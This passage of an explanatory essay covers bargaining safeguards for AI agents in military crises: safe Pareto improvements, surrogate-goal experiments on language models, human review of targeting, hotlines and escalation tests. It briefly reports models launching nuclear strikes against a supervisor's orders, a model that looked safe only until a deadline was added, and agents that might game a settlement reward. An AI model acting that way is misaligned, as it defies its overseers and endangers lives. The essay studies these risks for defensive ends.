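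Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's data give some support for scoring compromise this way. But an agent that earns half a point for every settlement could start quarrels to settle them, so the builders would have to subtract points for crises it helped to cause. It might also accept a worthless agreement just to earn the half point. Cautious objectives backfired in Lamparth and colleagues' war game, so a new objective needs testing before anyone relies on it.

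### Safe Pareto improvements

Changing Borland's objectives may leave Borland worse off if Arland exploits the change. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how two sides bargain that leaves each at least as well off as before, however they would otherwise have bargained.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert with oil under it. Each appoints a representative, who either demands the desert or refrains. Both countries normally raise armies, because a country without one would be open to invasion. If both representatives then demand the desert, the countries fight a war with a payoff of −3 for each.

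The countries could instead tell their representatives to leave the armies at home, but to treat a clash of demands as if it were still a war. In each cell, Aliceland's number comes first:

| Choices | Result with armies | Representatives' scores without armies | Real result without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
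| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both refrain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The representatives face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same choices. The only difference is that a clash no longer kills anyone, so the countries can see that they gain without knowing how likely a clash is. In the game's symmetric equilibrium, each representative demands the desert one time in four, so the change removes a 1-in-16 chance of war and raises each country's average result from 0.75 to 1.

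A simpler deal, such as tossing a coin for the desert, would require more agreement. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) point out in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that if each driver in a game of chicken expects the other to swerve, each will think that agreeing to a coin toss means giving up a certain win. Each also has a reason to claim that he expects to win, whether or not he believes it.

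Sauerberg and Oesterheld also let the players pay each other. In their version of chicken, a crash worth −9 to each driver becomes a lottery worth −2, and a driver who swerves alone ends up with 3 instead of 1. The lottery still results in a real crash five times in twelve, so an improvement can leave some risk of disaster. In randomly generated games, payments made such improvements possible substantially more often.

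A surrogate goal applies the same idea to threats, and only one side has to change its agent. Suppose Arland threatens to shell a village unless Borland gives up the valley. Borland could build its agent to care as much about shells hitting an empty quarry as about shells hitting the village. Threatening the quarry would then be no harder for Arland and just as likely to win it the valley. If Borland's agent refuses and Arland shells the quarry, nobody dies. Arland might still threaten the village, so Borland could make its agent slightly less willing to give in to that threat.

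In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to give language models a surrogate goal. They wrote 101 scenarios in which someone threatens either to spend money on harming the user or to burn the same amount of their own money. A model with the surrogate goal should give in to both threats equally often.

Simply explaining the goal in the prompt worked poorly. Further training on examples did much better, and so did a three-step method:

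1. One copy of the model decides whether the message contains a surrogate threat.
2. Another copy rewrites it as the ordinary threat.
3. A third copy, which has never seen the original, responds.

The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. The researchers checked for these with another 1,216 scenarios, because a model with a strong aversion to burning money might start campaigning against artists who burn banknotes.

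The experiment used models from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation, which could only give in or refuse. Without special instructions, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The results show that builders can make a model treat two threats alike, but not that a rival would believe the model does so.

### Getting both sides to accept

In the desert example, the improvement is safe only if both countries follow the instructions they announced, so each needs to be able to believe the other. If Aliceland secretly tells its representative to demand the desert every time, its average result rises from 1 to 1.75, while an honest Bobbesia gets 0.25 instead of the 0.75 it could expect with armies.

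The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, gives several reasons why a side might refuse the arrangement. It may fear that its rival will demand more once clashes are less harmful, or that the rival will stay out and bargain harder against those who join. The two sides may also insist on different improvements, which recreates the original dispute. To address the first fear, the group suggests joining only if the rival makes the same demands it would have made without the arrangement. A program might prove this by showing its code, but Schwartz and Horowitz doubt that a state would show an enemy the code of a weapon.

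Some promises are easier to check. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies commitments whose breach the other side can detect afterwards, including promises not to use certain options. Bobbesia could use its satellites to detect an army entering the desert, but not a secret instruction to Aliceland's representative.

Another approach leaves the original demands unchanged. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), two programs bargain as usual and switch to a better outcome only if their demands would have led to waste. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of a simulated war whose result both sides honour instead of fighting a real one, and mentions single combat as a historical precedent. However, the loser of a simulated war would still have an army and a strong reason to dispute the simulation. For now,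 the approach is more promising for software agents that can inspect each other than for governments.

### Real authority and nominal approval

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a statement on human control of nuclear weapons, aimed at preventing a machine from launching on a false alarm. Both countries gave up very little by making it, and neither can check that the other complies. The UN General Assembly has adopted resolutions on autonomous weapons and on AI in nuclear command, but they don't bind states, and several nuclear powers voted against the one on nuclear command.

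The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each shot. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary can waive this when the military need is urgent. A weapon must also finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator. The time limit helps only if it is short enough.

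A person can have the final say and still have very little control. In Gaza, an Israeli system called Lavender produced about 37,000 potential targets, and officers reportedly spent around 20 seconds on each. The Forge cites an error rate of up to 10 percent, which would mean up to about 3,700 mistaken names. Rautenbach (2025), in *Play to prevent*, cautions that the account of the 20-second checks comes from six unnamed intelligence officers and remains largely unverified.

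Officers need time to exercise real authority over recommendations. If the figures of 37,000 names and 20 seconds per check are right, the checks take about 206 hours of work in total. Ten minutes per name would take more than 6,000 hours, and an armed force that wants speed will be reluctant to spend that long. It could at least test how well its officers catch errors by planting known mistakes in the recommendations during exercises. An officer who approves 95 of 100 planted errors is not exercising real authority, and the cause may be automation bias, too little time, or fear of the consequences of refusing.

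### Hotlines and rules of the road

During the Cuban missile crisis, Washington needed about twelve hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's letters. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct link in 1963, using teleprinters so that leaders would have a written text and time to think. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, during the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, President Johnson used the link to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading towards the fighting were only going to help the ship. Such messages can prevent inadvertent escalation, but a hotline can't help if the exchange is over before anyone uses it. The Forge therefore suggests adding links between military commanders and agreeing on procedures for machine errors.

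The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement set rules for how American and Soviet warships behaved near each other. Captains had been steering dangerously close to force the other side to turn away. The agreement required them to keep clear of each other, to avoid simulating attacks by aiming guns or missiles, and to use agreed signals. Officers from the two navies met every year to review complaints. Serious incidents became less common, though better relations in the 1970s may be part of the reason. The agreement couldn't stop deliberate collisions. In 1988 Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, on orders, because the Soviet government objected to their route.

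Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre have proposed a similar agreement for autonomous vehicles. It could set minimum distances, standardise signals and keep machines out of certain areas. Software could follow a distance rule more reliably than a captain who may be too proud to give way, and changes agreed at the annual meeting could be made by updating the software. But a rival that knows an unmanned boat will always keep 500 metres away could use a few fishing boats to drive it off.

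Agreements about software are harder to verify, as Fujimoto and Benz (2026) explain in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. Inspectors could tell a banned Soviet SS-20 missile from a permitted SS-25 by measuring neutrons. Nobody has a comparable instrument for AI, and an autonomous boat can look exactly like a remote-controlled one. Agreements about distances and signals avoid this problem because anyone with radar can check compliance.

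In September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on advanced AI, Axios reported. The next exchange was due by November. There is no public sign yet that either side has used the channel for an incident, so its value is unknown. Either side could use it to send an accident claim like the one in Borland's revised rule, if the person who answers has authority over the weapons.

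### The 2026 talks on autonomous weapons

The UN talks in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that governments agreed to spend two years developing an instrument and left open whether it would be binding. The Secretary-General had wanted a binding instrument finished by the end of 2026, and 163 states in a General Assembly committee had backed negotiations the month before.

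About 100 countries at the UN talks on autonomous weapons wanted binding rules soon, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. The talks are held under a convention that has 128 parties and works by consensus, so a single government can block a decision.

A treaty on autonomous weapons might not do much about escalation, because a weapon that harms no civilians can still start a war. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or target people directly, and to restrict the rest. There is good reason to want these bans, which are mainly meant to protect people from machines that choose whom to kill, but they would not cover Borland's original rule, which is predictable and targets a bridge. Whether the restrictions on other weapons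 would cover it depends on details that nobody has agreed on.

### Testing before a crisis

Changing a language model's settings and instructions is much easier than negotiating a treaty. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' experiment with a small model, Mistral-7B, and tried two kinds of change. One lowered the model's temperature, which controls how random its choices are. The other added fewer than 50 words of instructions to a prompt of about 1,800 words.

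| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Summary of research on escalation | Less than 1 point lower | 8% |
| Instruction to weigh goals against unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to consider how to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

The last instruction also eliminated nuclear actions, which had occurred about six times in ten runs. The countries still escalated over the 14 days, but their average score on the final day was 6.5 instead of 11.1.

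Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They tested only one model and one peaceful starting scenario, with ten runs of each version, which is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. They also acknowledge that they didn't measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a model that surrendered everything might have scored well.

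Lowering the temperature could even make escalation more likely, because it makes a model pick its most likely option more often. Suppose a model must choose between a strike and a phone call. If it strikes 10 percent of the time at temperature 1, it will strike about 1 percent of the time at 0.5. But if it strikes 60 percent of the time at temperature 1, it will strike 69 percent of the time at 0.5 and almost 100 percent of the time at 0.01. A lower temperature therefore helps only when the model already chooses the phone call more often than the strike.

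Instructions can fail too. Fujimoto and Benz describe experiments by Xu and colleagues in which some of the 12 newer models tested launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and better reasoning didn't reduce the danger.

Payne's tournament gives the best reason to vary test conditions, since GPT-5.2 looked safe until the games had a deadline. Testers could try three deadlines, three objectives and four opponents, for 36 combinations. The opponents should include one that exploits restraint and one that makes a mistake and apologises. A model that never uses nuclear weapons in 50 runs could still use them in up to 6 percent of cases. Lowering that limit to 1 percent takes about 300 runs per combination, or 10,800 in total. Software can feasibly do that many runs, but testers would have to repeat them whenever someone updated the model or its instructions.

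People need testing too, because most systems will be advising them, but they can't play that many games. Rautenbach argues for simplified wargames that researchers can repeat dozens or hundreds of times, changing one thing at a time, such as whether the players have an AI adviser. Researchers could also use such games to measure how often an officer catches a model's bad advice.

### Can a rival exploit restraint?

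Arland might read Borland's new rule and plan around it, for example by sending small patrols with the accident code or finishing a land grab within the hour's pause. An opponent might also plan around generous tit-for-tat.

Some evidence supports this. The Forge argues that Iran shot down the Global Hawk partly because it expected a mild reaction to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. It also describes wargames in which Erik Lin-Greenberg found that militaries retaliate less forcefully after losing a drone than after losing a crewed plane. Clashes may therefore become more frequent when the expected retaliation is milder. Restraint can still reduce the total harm. If it cuts the harm from each clash by 80 percent, clashes would have to become more than five times as common to leave Borland worse off.

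A restrained response can also still deter an attack. Arland is deterred if it expects to lose more than it gains, and its gain may be much smaller than the harm it does. If a raid gains Arland 1 and harms Borland by 2, a response that harms Arland by 1.6 is smaller than the provocation but still leaves Arland worse off. The objection that restraint makes attacks profitable is stronger when Arland keeps what it takes. If it seizes the valley, which is worth 5 to each side, a response four-fifths as large leaves Arland ahead by 1.

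Borland can protect the accident clause by counting accident claims. If honest crossings happen about twice a year, the chance of three in any month is around 1 in 1,500, so a third claim within a month is a good reason to suspend the clause. Arland's commanders need to know how to make the guns stop, so Borland should publish at least that part of the rule. It could keep its other restraints secret, as McNaughton wanted to do with the circuit breaker for the bombing of North Vietnam.

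The pause is harder to protect. Borland can exempt soldiers acting in self-defense from the pause, but that won't recover a valley that Arland occupied without firing a shot. To keep the valley, Borland would do better to station troops there beforehand than to shorten the pause at the bridge.
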